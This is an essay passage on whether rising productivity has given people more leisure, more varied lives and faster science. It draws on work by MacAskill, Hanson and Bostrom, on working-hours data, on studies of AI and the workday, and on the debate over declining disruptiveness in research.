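The philosopher William MacAskill gives a different reason for wanting growth to continue. In the chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. Staying still is no safer than climbing, because the climber will eventually tire and fall. If technology had stopped at its 1920s level, for example, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels or give up much of industry. A civilisation could also get stuck at a point where a small group can engineer a deadly virus and nobody can reliably stop it from spreading.

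Suppose a civilisation at such a point has a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself each year. If it takes a century to get past that point, its chance of surviving is about 90 per cent. If it takes a thousand years, the chance falls to 37 per cent. MacAskill therefore thinks a plateau can be dangerous even if everyone is comfortable.

He thinks stagnation is a real possibility because new ideas are getting harder to find and populations may shrink. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, explains the theory behind this worry, though he criticizes the theory severely. In a simple version, the number of new ideas each year is λ × S × A^φ, where A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of people looking for new ones, and λ is how productive those people are. The exponent φ measures how much existing ideas help people find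 new ones.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is 1, so the stock of ideas grows at the rate λS and a constant number of equally productive researchers can keep growth going indefinitely. If φ is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once the stock has quadrupled. Maintaining the growth rate then requires recruiting more researchers or making each one more productive, and a shrinking population makes recruitment harder. Naudé cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that if the world's population fell by 1 per cent a year, economic growth would reach zero in 85 to 250 years.

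A more efficient research system would help if it raised λ, but pushing firms to compete harder might not raise it. In the theory of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, new products destroy the value of old ones. Firms may therefore spend their research budgets on tiny improvements that take a rival's customers, or on patents meant only to keep others out. The best level of competition is strong enough to give firms a reason to innovate but weak enough to let them recover the cost, and Naudé doubts that any government could find it.

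His larger objection is that the theory neglects energy. Even if all energy were clean, he points out, 2.3 per cent annual growth in its use would produce enough waste heat in 400 years to boil the surface of the Earth. Greater efficiency doesn't automatically reduce energy use. James Watt's engines needed much less coal than Newcomen's for the same work, but that made steam worth using in many more places, and Britain burned more coal than ever. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect, now called the Jevons paradox, in 1865.

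MacAskill agrees that growth can't go on forever, so his case depends only on enough growth to reach a safe level of technology. Such a level may exist, but nobody has observed one, and technological progress itself creates some of the dangers along the way.

### When faster growth makes people safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) address that difficulty with a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They examine how faster technological progress affects the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, which they call the hazard rate, and the chance that one ever happens.

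If the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist, a civilisation that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving a stage that lasts a century, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving one that lasts fifty years.

The other part concerns what people choose to buy. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of potential output that people consume, spending the rest on safety. People then consume A × x, and in a simple case the yearly hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, so better technology raises the hazard and consuming a smaller share lowers it. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, technology improves a thousandfold, and people cut the share they consume to a hundredth of what it was. They then consume ten times as much as before and face a tenth of the hazard.

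They would choose something like this because an extra pound of consumption matters less to rich people, and they have a more valuable future to lose. In the model, the hazard rate therefore rises at first, when people are poor and care mostly about consuming more, and later falls. If it falls fast enough, civilisation has a real chance of surviving indefinitely, and faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner.

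This depends on β being larger than α. If both are 1, the hazard is proportional to consumption, so people can't consume more without more danger. The value of an extra pound must also fall by more than half each time people's consumption doubles. Nobody knows whether real dangers behave like this. Spending more on inspections might greatly reduce the danger from nuclear weapons but do very little to reduce the danger from a virus that a student can make at home.

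The act of inventing something may also be dangerous. If an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, doing it ten years sooner does not reduce that chance, and hurrying may raise it by leaving less time for checks. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for both this kind of risk and bad policy. The policy problem looks serious, because a country that slows down for safety bears all the losses from the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else.

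They call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises as poor countries develop and falls once they are rich. Naudé cites a study of 214 countries that rejected this pattern for carbon emissions and found that emissions can start rising again at high incomes. Carbon emissions are a different problem from extinction risk, and many countries have cut their emissions while growing. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that rich societies will spend enough on safety just because they can afford to.

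### Hanson's happy poor

MacAskill and Keynes both expect people to be rich, but Robin Hanson, who modelled the race between star colonists, defends a competitive future in which most people are poor. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he points out that if income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income growth must therefore nearly stop at some point. Hanson, like Bostrom, expects that unless somebody restricts population growth, it will push most people close to subsistence.

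Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent this, but Hanson is much less worried. He writes that our descendants "will be basically happy in such a world", and he expects more variety than exists today, because they would be free to spread through space and redesign their bodies and minds, and would split into a vast range of creatures and local cultures. He thinks the present is the strange period, a "dreamtime" in which wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that don't help them survive.

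The essay gives no argument for the happiness. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is more detailed. In it, the first human-level AIs are uploads, which he calls "ems". An employer who needs another accountant can copy one. Wages then fall to about the cost of the hardware, as in Bostrom's account, but a passage on Econlib adds that this happens only if enough ems agree to be copied and they don't organise to avoid competing with each other. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, typically running a thousand times faster than a person. Many would exist for only a few hours, to do one task. Biological humans would have to retire, but as a group they would be rich.

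Ems would be poor and would spend most of their time at work, but unlike poor peasants they need never be hungry, cold or ill, and a virtual palace costs little more to run than a virtual hut. A blog review, also called *The Age of Em* (2016), concludes that most of these ems would be too comfortable to be considered charity cases. A commenter on the review guesses that a typical em would earn about 10 per cent more than subsistence.

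The ems would also still have human minds. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy a brain long before they understand it well enough to take it apart, so nobody would know how to remove friendship, jokes and love from the ems. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers depend on the opposite assumption, that engineers can separate a mind into modules. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is therefore about neuroscience and might be settled one day.

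Some of it is about ethics. The lives of a trillion ems, each barely worth living, could have more total value than the lives of a few billion contented people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion" in 1984, and philosophers still disagree about whether to accept it. Someone who doesn't judge outcomes by total value may see little gain in having so many ems.

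Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports surveys in which people living in poverty do not share the romantic view that some others have of it. These surveys are good evidence against any claim that poor humans are as happy as rich ones, though they bear less on ems who feel no hunger. Lack of variety is a bigger problem for Hanson's picture, because a trillion copies of a few hundred hard workers would include few kinds of people, far from the explosion of new creatures he predicted in 2009. He thinks the age of em would be brief, so perhaps the explosion comes later.

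In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years after the first essay, Hanson admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be for people to return to behaviour that helps them survive. This matters to anyone relying on his cheerful account of the far future, because many generations would have to live through the change.

### Purpose when nobody needs to try

Keynes worried that if efficiency did everything its defenders hope, people might have nothing to do. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever" in heaven, where others would do the singing. He thought only the singers would find such a life tolerable, and that few people can sing.

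Bostrom took up the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), twenty years after his gloomy essay on evolution. He imagines a "solved world", where technology is close to its limits and people have ended war, poverty and bad government. Machines do all the paid work, and they make many hobbies pointless too. People who garden for vegetables, run to stay healthy or study to learn Greek could get the same results sooner from a robot, a pill or a direct change to the brain. A machine might even be more patient with a child than the child's own parent. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, to distinguish it from merely losing one's job.

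Bostrom offers five defences against the charge that life in a solved world would be empty. The simplest is pleasure, since people could feel wonderful all the time and technology could remove their boredom. Many philosophers find this answer shallow, but Bostrom thinks that people with comfortable lives underrate it and that anyone in severe pain would see its appeal.

He next answers that people could take this pleasure in worthy things. Someone could delight in a piece of music or a mathematical proof because she understood how good it was. People could also do things for their own sake, as when they dance or play cards. They would still study a protein or a lost language out of curiosity, as Moulines wanted scientists to do.

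Some people want to achieve something difficult, though, and a solved world has few difficulties left. Bostrom suggests artificial purpose for them, which means adopting a goal they can reach only by their own efforts. Golfers already do this when they follow rules that make it hard to get a ball into a hole, instead of carrying it there. Someone who found it too easy to give up could promise a friend to continue, or use technology to make herself care more about the goal.

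Critics can reply that a golfer knows that nothing depends on whether she makes her putt. A nurse may want her patients to need her, and a game with imaginary patients would not satisfy that wish. Bostrom accepts that people would lose some purposes of this kind. But nurses are needed only because people are ill, and hardly anyone would want cancer to continue so that oncologists could have meaningful careers.

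His fifth answer comes closest to giving the nurse what she wants. Some purposes depend on other people's wishes and on shared traditions, and a machine can't take them over by performing better. If a daughter wants her father to sing at her wedding, a superb robot tenor won't satisfy her. Her father has a real reason to practise, and it doesn't matter much that he can't sing. He would lose that reason if she stopped caring who sang, and in a world where people can edit their own desires, she could decide to stop caring.

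## Whether productivity gains gave people freer and more varied lives

Bostrom's solved world is hypothetical, but output per hour in industrial countries has been rising for a century and a half. If efficiency gives people freer and more varied lives, they should by now have more free time than their great-grandparents had and more ways to spend it. Historians can check working time fairly well because employers and governments recorded it. Variety is harder to check, partly because nobody kept records of people's hobbies in 1870.

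### Working hours since 1870

In 1870, full-time production workers in industrial countries worked an average of 3,131 hours a year, or sixty hours a week with no weeks off. By 2000, the average worker in the same countries worked 1,627 hours. These averages come from Huberman and Minns (2007), *The times they are not changin’*, which covers eleven European countries, Australia, Canada and the United States. Holidays and vacations grew from about 14 days a year to 33 over the same period, and in the Netherlands from four days to more than 37. According to Our World in Data, American workers typically had only Sunday off each week until about the 1940s.

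The two averages don't measure quite the same thing. The early figures cover full-time production workers, while those from 1950 onwards are total hours divided by all workers, including part-timers. For Denmark in 2000, the older method would give about 160 hours more. Starting in 1870 may also exaggerate the long-term fall in hours. The economic historian Robert Whaples reports an estimate that American working hours rose by about 10 per cent over the nineteenth century, so part of the later fall only reversed an increase caused by early industry. But taking a tenth off the American figure for 1870 still leaves about 2,800 hours, a thousand more than Americans work now.

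The table shows each country's annual working hours divided by 52, for comparison with Keynes's fifteen-hour week. The figures for 2023 come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| | 1870 | 1929 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 63 | 41 | 26 |
| United States | 60 | 45 | 35 |

Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour work week by 2030. Since he wrote, Germans have moved a little over halfway to that figure, and Americans about a third of the way. He will almost certainly be wrong, though less wrong about Germany than people usually suppose. Workers in Mexico still average about 2,200 hours a year, and Gilmore, in a chapter for the OECD, stresses that the gaps between countries remain large.

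Americans produce at least as much per hour as Germans and work about 450 hours a year more, so productivity alone can't explain the difference. Huberman and Minns found that the gap had begun to open before 1913. Hours fell faster in Europe, where wages were growing faster, pay was more equal and more men were getting the vote. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893, and laws limiting the working week followed. Henning's *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (2019) uses New Zealand's history to challenge what he sees as Huberman and Minns's case against government action outside Europe. Their Belgian example at least fits what Marx saw in the English mills, where Parliament legislated the shorter days that machines had made economically possible.

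### Why economists disagree about leisure

Hours per worker can fall while a population works as much as before, if more people take jobs. American men aged 25 to 54 averaged 49 hours of market work a week in 1900 and 37 in 2005. The average for women of the same age rose from 8 hours to 26.

The economists Ramey and Francis (2009) started with the 168 hours in a week and subtracted 77 for sleep, meals and washing. They also subtracted time spent on work, school, housework, childcare and commuting, and counted the rest as leisure.

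| Hours a week, Americans aged 14 and over | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Market work | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| School and homework | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Housework and childcare | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Commuting | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 40.6 |

Productivity rose about ninefold over this period, while leisure rose by a tenth. People aged 25 to 54 had no more leisure in 2005 than in 1900, while those over 65 gained fourteen hours a week. Americans did gain a great deal of leisure over a whole lifetime, nearly all of it from living longer. A 14-year-old born in 1890 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure over the rest of her life, compared with an estimated 143,000 for one born in 2000.

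The small weekly gain in leisure depends heavily on not counting school as leisure. In 1900 Americans aged 14 to 17 averaged 21 hours of work a week and 6 of school. By 2005 they averaged 3 of work and 24 of school. If school counted as leisure, the average gain for everyone over 14 would rise from 3.7 hours a week to 5.6. Few teenagers would call school leisure, but a girl who moved from a cotton mill to a classroom gained something even if her leisure hours stayed the same, and Ramey and Francis acknowledge that school was probably less unpleasant than work.

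Much housework also shifted from women to men. Women aged 25 to 54 did 50 hours of it a week in 1900 and 31 in 2005, while men went from 4 hours to 17, so the total barely changed. Washing machines made the work much lighter but not necessarily shorter. These estimates are also sensitive to the method used. An earlier version of the study, *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2006), used the whole population, including young children, and found no increase in leisure per head.

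Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, reached a much more positive conclusion. Using time-diary surveys, they found that leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women between 1965 and 2003. They studied a period that started later, left out students and retired people, and classified activities differently.

Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, examined Aguiar and Hurst's categories and found that much of the gain in leisure came from how activities were classified. Researchers in 1965 recorded lunch at the office as a meal at work, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as work. The 2003 survey recorded the same lunch as eating and drinking, which most of Aguiar and Hurst's definitions treat as leisure, so lunch breaks moved from work to leisure without any change in how people spent their day. When Ramey excluded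 all meals and breaks from work, the fall in working time shrank from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2. Similarly, the 2003 survey grouped raking leaves with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure.

Aguiar and Hurst disagreed with Ramey about whether childcare is leisure. They were willing to count it as leisure because parents enjoy it. Ramey considered both whether people can pay someone else to do a task and how much they enjoy it. In a 1985 survey, Americans rated their enjoyment of playing with children 8.8 out of 10 and reading to them 8.6. They rated ordinary childcare 6.4 and taking a child to the doctor or dentist 4.7, both below their jobs, which they rated 7. Ramey therefore counted playing with children and reading to them as leisure, and other childcare as work. With all her corrections, leisure rose by one to four hours for men and three to five for women.

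Part of the original finding survives. In an early version of their paper, Aguiar and Hurst also tried a narrow definition of leisure that covered only entertainment, socialising, relaxation and active recreation. Leisure by that definition still rose by 5.1 hours a week, according to the article *The Work You Do When You're Not at Work*. The two sides also agree that the gains were very unequal. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2009) reports that since the mid-1960s leisure had risen by eight hours a week for Americans who didn't finish high school and had fallen by six for graduates. Some of those eight hours may belong to people who wanted a job and couldn't find one, since unemployed people's free time also counts as leisure.

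On any of these estimates, Americans took most of their gains as goods and rather little as time.

### What people do with free time

In the American Time Use Survey for 2024, people aged 15 and over averaged about five hours of leisure a day. They spent about half of it watching television and about 35 minutes socialising. People in a 1985 survey rated television 7.8, above hobbies at 7.3, though a critic like Marcuse would find so much viewing depressing.

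A diary can't show whether someone did something for its own sake. A man who writes "exercise" after a Saturday run may love running or may be afraid of a heart attack. Even reading to a child can be preparation for something else. In NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, a research summary, Ramey argues that American parents spend more time on childcare partly to get their children into good colleges, by tutoring them and filling their afternoons with activities that look good on an application. She tested this in Canada, where universities are not steeply ranked and competition for places is milder, and found that college-educated parents' childcare time had not risen in twenty years. If she is right, some of what looks like family life is competition for a fixed number of college places.

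People also do some parts of their paid work because they enjoy them. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans models workers who give extra unpaid time to the tasks they like. A vet, for example, might linger over the animals and neglect the records. Under one kind of hourly contract, her employer can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop her from spending longer on her favourite. This gives the employer an additional reason to automate that task, which would remove the part of her job she would have done without pay. The result is theoretical, and it disappears if the employer can pay a salary for an exact mixture of tasks, but it describes a kind of narrowing that counts of working hours would not show.

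### Why saved time can feel scarce

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa tried to explain why people with many time-saving devices feel short of time. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), he pointed out that a faster method saves time only if people don't use it more. Suppose a letter takes twelve minutes to write and an email takes three. Replacing ten letters with ten emails would cut the work from two hours to half an hour, but someone who now writes sixty emails spends three hours on them. On Rosa's account, people feel rushed whenever the number of things they do grows faster than the speed at which they can do them.

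The number grows partly because everyone else has the faster method too. When letters took two days, nobody expected an answer the same afternoon. Rosa also thought that society itself changes faster, so skills, software and even friendships need more upkeep. He compared people to someone who has to climb a slope that keeps sliding downhill just to stay in the same place. A translator who takes a year off returns to find that her clients have moved on. Rushed people then want faster tools, and the cycle repeats.

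Rosa also gave a cultural reason. People who don't expect an afterlife may try to fit as much as possible into this life. But the books, cities and careers within reach multiply much faster than anyone can read, visit or pursue them, so each person misses a larger share of what she could have done. She may feel that she is falling behind even if her life is far fuller than her grandmother's.

The survey evidence fits Rosa's account until the early 1990s. The share of Americans who said they always felt rushed rose from about a quarter in 1965 to more than a third in the early 1990s, even though Aguiar and Hurst found that leisure grew during those years. But the sociologist John Robinson found that the share had fallen back by 2010, when nearly everyone had email and a mobile phone. Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee (2007) found that people with higher earnings complained more about lack of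 time even when they worked the same hours as others, which supports Linder's account at least as well as Rosa's. Anyone with email has surely experienced something like the mechanism Rosa describes, but it is much less clear whether it gets steadily worse as technology improves.

### Longer days with AI

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, tested whether artificial intelligence has started to shorten the working day. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so they compared the 2022 and 2023 American Time Use Surveys. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could help with their tasks and checked whether hours changed more in those near the top.

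Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to AI was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. To test this over a longer period, Jiang and colleagues measured exposure for 124,385 people surveyed from 2004 to 2023, using a language model to compare descriptions of their jobs with AI patents. The same increase in exposure was then associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that after they adjusted for lasting differences between occupations. People spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time hardly changed.

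Jiang and colleagues offer several explanations for the longer hours. If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, workers and employers both have a reason to want more hours, much as Watt's engine made it worth burning more coal. AI also makes people easier to monitor. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that suited remote work and were more exposed to monitoring software. The increase was also larger where workers had few employers to choose from, or where firms faced stiff competition and had to pass the gains on to customers.

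The size of the 2023 effect is hard to believe, though. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of organisations used generative AI that year. If a third of the exposed workers used it and nobody else's hours changed, each user must have worked about eleven extra hours a week. The survey also interviews different people each year, and offices were still adjusting after the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on either.

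Newer studies are suggestive but narrow. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye followed a technology company of about 200 people for eight months. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026 that employees who used AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares jobs on the freelance site Upwork that involve AI with jobs that don't. Clients offered only about 9 per cent more per hour for AI-related work, and about 1.5 per cent more after adjustment, but they bought noticeably more hours on each contract. More hours per contract don't necessarily mean a longer working day, since the freelancer may have fewer clients.

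These studies show no sign so far that AI is bringing the fifteen-hour week closer. But they mostly cover early tools, and the diaries end in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable systems people have begun using since.

### More choices for each person, fewer languages

In 1870 about half of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 per cent do. This is strong evidence of a gain in variety, because workers are now spread much more evenly over different kinds of work. New job titles are weaker evidence. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940, but some of those jobs differ from older ones mainly in the software workers use.

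Cheap travel and communication made it easier for people with unusual hobbies to find each other. If one person in ten thousand likes restoring barometers, an enthusiast in a village of five hundred will probably never meet another. A city of a million would have about a hundred, and a website can bring together thousands. The share of people living outside their country of birth also rose, from 2.3 per cent in 1970 to 3.7 per cent, or about 304 million people, in 2024.

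People have also gained more freedom to choose their partners and beliefs, but productivity gains explain less of this change. Sixteen American states banned marriage between people of different races until 1967, though they were already among the richest places in history. The Supreme Court ended those bans in a case brought by a Virginia couple. Saudi Arabia is rich and still forbids public worship by non-Muslims. Wealth may help people leave a family or church they depend on, but the law usually has to change as well.

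The clearest loss of variety is in languages. People speak about 7,000 languages, and linguists consider nearly half endangered. The biologist Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2022) examined 51 possible influences on the endangerment of 6,511 languages, including climate, laws, roads and schools. More roads and more years of schooling were associated with greater endangerment, but contact with neighbouring languages by itself was not. The team estimated that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within forty years, to at least one language a month.

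Roads and schools also gave people many of their new choices. Suppose a girl grows up in a mountain valley whose language has eight hundred speakers. A new road lets her study nursing in the city, where everyone teaches in the national language. She marries a man from another valley, and they speak the national language to their children because it is the only one they share. At every step, she has more choices than her mother had. If most of her generation does the same, the language will die with them, along with whatever a future William Jones might have learned from it.

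Many families had less choice than hers. Teachers in Wales, Canada and Australia punished children for speaking their own languages, and Bromham's figures don't distinguish schools that did this from schools that only taught in another language. Schools can teach in two languages, so education need not lead to language loss.

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen describes the same pattern in food and art. When Leeds gets sushi and Lima gets curry, people in both cities have more to choose from, but the cities become more alike. Whether variety has grown depends on whether one counts the options open to each person or the differences between places.

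### Farmers and foragers

A more productive way of living can spread even when it leaves the people living it worse off. The researcher Guive Assadi gives the change from foraging to farming as a possible example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. Farming produces more calories per acre, and Jared Diamond estimated that an acre can feed ten to a hundred times as many farmers as foragers. Farmers could therefore outnumber foragers and take their land, even if each farmer had a duller diet, more disease and a master to obey. Ancient DNA fits this account in Europe, where descendants of farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the foragers, most of whom never decided to take up farming.

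Working hours may have risen as well. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) observed the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom have taken up farming. Those who mainly farmed worked about thirty hours a week outside the camp, and those who mainly foraged about twenty. Women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure. But the Agta have modern neighbours and markets, so they are an imperfect guide to the Stone Age.

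Skeletons give more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies from around the world, most of which found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people began to farm. James Wood and colleagues objected in 1992 that a cemetery with many damaged skeletons might belong to the healthier village, because many diseases take months or years to mark the bones. A weak child who catches one may die within a week and leave unmarked bones, while a stronger child survives long enough for the damage to appear.

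Height avoids part of this problem. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) used DNA from 167 ancient Europeans to estimate how tall each should have grown, then measured their bones. Relative to their predicted heights, early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. This makes it likely that many farmers ate badly or were often ill as children. It can't show whether they were unhappy, and they may have valued a full granary or a permanent house more than a few centimetres of height. Assadi grants that farming may have been the better life, but argues that competition would have spread it either way.

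Two centuries of industry are a short trial, given that farming took more than two thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain. They refute the claim that higher productivity always reduces people's free time and choices, but they are much weaker evidence that the gains will last. Through nearly the whole period, employers needed workers and output grew faster than the population, so we can't learn from it how people would fare without those conditions. Early farmers may have been pleased with their first two centuries too, while they still had game to hunt and spare land to farm. The industrial countries also traded with one another and copied each other's machines and laws, so their experience is closer to one trial than to fourteen separate ones.

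## Whether efficient research narrows and slows science

Industrial countries spent part of their productivity gains on science. Americans now put about 23 times as much effort into research as they did in the 1930s, but their economy grows no faster. Each researcher may be achieving less, or much of what researchers achieve may not appear in the growth figures. If each researcher is achieving less, the pursuit of efficiency is only one possible cause.

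### Growth per researcher

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. If an industry once grew 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers and now needs 4,000 to grow at the same rate, its research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

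Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine too. For the American economy as a whole, it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every thirteen years.

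The size of the fall depends on counting every doubling as an equal achievement. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a good phone chip had about 2 billion in 2014. Doubling the phone chip's count adds nearly a million times as many transistors as doubling the microprocessor's, for 18 times the effort. The economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that national productivity has grown by roughly the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. If so, the fall is smaller, but 23 times as many researchers would still be adding about the same amount each year.

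Neither way of counting reveals the cause. Dividing Naudé's formula for new ideas, λ × S × A^φ, by the stock of ideas, A, gives the growth rate, and dividing again by the number of researchers, S, gives research productivity, λ × A^(φ−1). Research productivity can fall because the remaining ideas are harder to find (φ is below 1) or because researchers work less effectively (λ has dropped). If λ never changed, the American figures put φ at about −2, so each doubling of the stock of ideas would cut research productivity to roughly an eighth. That is a very steep rise in difficulty, and a fall in λ could account for some of the lost productivity, but these data can't distinguish bad management from harder problems.

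### Papers that replace earlier ones

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on whether later authors cited each one instead of the work it had built on.

Suppose the laboratory director published a paper on yeast that cited five earlier papers. Over the next five years, ten papers cite hers but none of its sources, four cite hers and at least one of its sources, and six cite at least one of its sources but not hers. The paper's CD index is (10 − 4) / (10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later researchers stopped citing the earlier work.

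James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, although it gave chemists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave and the method helped win Kohn a Nobel prize. So a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

Average disruptiveness scores fell in every broad field. In the physical sciences, they fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed roughly constant, while the total number of papers rose enormously. Someone who cares about how often new research overturns earlier work might therefore find the falling averages less alarming.

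Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline was mostly an error in the records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing the same sources, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. The original study's averages included 972,161 papers with that score, but a bug in plotting software left them out of a chart. When Holst and colleagues removed entries with no listed references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

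An invented example shows how this could happen.

| | 1950 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers recorded without references, each scoring 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Average score of all other papers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average score of all papers | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The overall average drops by two thirds because librarians and software get better at recording references, even though science stays the same. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references, and 93 of them had some.

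Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) pointed out in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that Holst and colleagues had used a different and messier database. It contained editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Captain Underpants books, none of which would normally cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 were also in the original database, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

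Park and colleagues then removed every entry without references from their critics' data and still found a decline. The average paper of 2010 ranked about 15.5 percentile points lower for disruptiveness than the average paper of 1945. In their own data, using their critics' statistical correction, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize.

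The reply makes it unlikely that bad records explain the whole decline. But 0.082 is much less than the original fall of 0.36 in the physical sciences, though part of the difference may come from other adjustments in the same calculation. Park and colleagues also stress that their result is statistically significant, but with more than 20 million papers, almost any difference would be.

Longer reference lists could also lower the scores. If four of the ten authors who cited only the director's paper had also cited one of her sources out of thoroughness, her score would have been −0.1 instead of 0.3. Park and colleagues adjusted for changing citation habits and say that a decline remains. They also note that other researchers have found disruptiveness rising in AI and in fetal surgery, which would be odd if longer reference lists explained the whole decline.

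The 2023 study considered it unlikely that scientists had simply found the easy discoveries first, since fields as different as physics and sociology declined at similar rates. It suggested that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, and recommended sabbaticals and less emphasis on the number of papers. This reasoning resembles Moulines's and has the same gap. A shared social cause would affect every field, but so would a shared change in how people write references.

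Modern performance targets are hard to blame for the decline, because research productivity and disruptiveness had already fallen a long way by 1986, when Britain held its first national assessment of university research. Competitive grants for specific projects, which spread soon after 1945, fit the dates better. So does the growing amount that a scientist has to learn before she can add anything. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that American inventors were getting their first patent later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

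### Crowded fields

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans used about 90 million papers to compare the number published each year in 241 subjects with how citations were distributed. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent received 1.5 per cent of citations. When it published 100,000, they received 5.7 per cent. In larger fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it.

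Chu and Evans think readers in a large field cannot keep up with new papers, so they fall back on the ones everyone knows. An author with an unusual idea then has to present it as a variation on one of those papers, or reviewers won't know what to make of it. This is plausible, given how many papers journals publish. Readers had the opposite problem in the eighteenth century. A Birmingham instrument maker in 1750, for example, had trouble getting hold of enough to read. Naudé describes Joel Mokyr's account of that period, in which easier access to useful knowledge helped bring about the Industrial Revolution.

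The evidence is only correlational. Fields age as they grow, and researchers in an old field might settle on its classics even if the field stayed small.

Crowding would also result from efficiency only if scientists had become faster at producing papers, and they may not have. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière (2016) examined the early careers of more than 40,000 researchers over a century. Recent scientists had their names on more papers than their predecessors, but they also had more co-authors. Once Fanelli and Larivière divided each paper among its authors, output per person had not risen, so fields grew mainly because they had more scientists.

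### Money that tolerates failure

A funder can test the value of slack more directly by giving some scientists more of it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, does roughly this. In the 1990s it appointed biologists for five years at a time and let them change direction freely. The first review was lenient, and anyone the institute dropped got two more years of reduced funding. An ordinary grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, pays for a particular project for three to five years. To get another grant, a scientist usually has to show results from that project.

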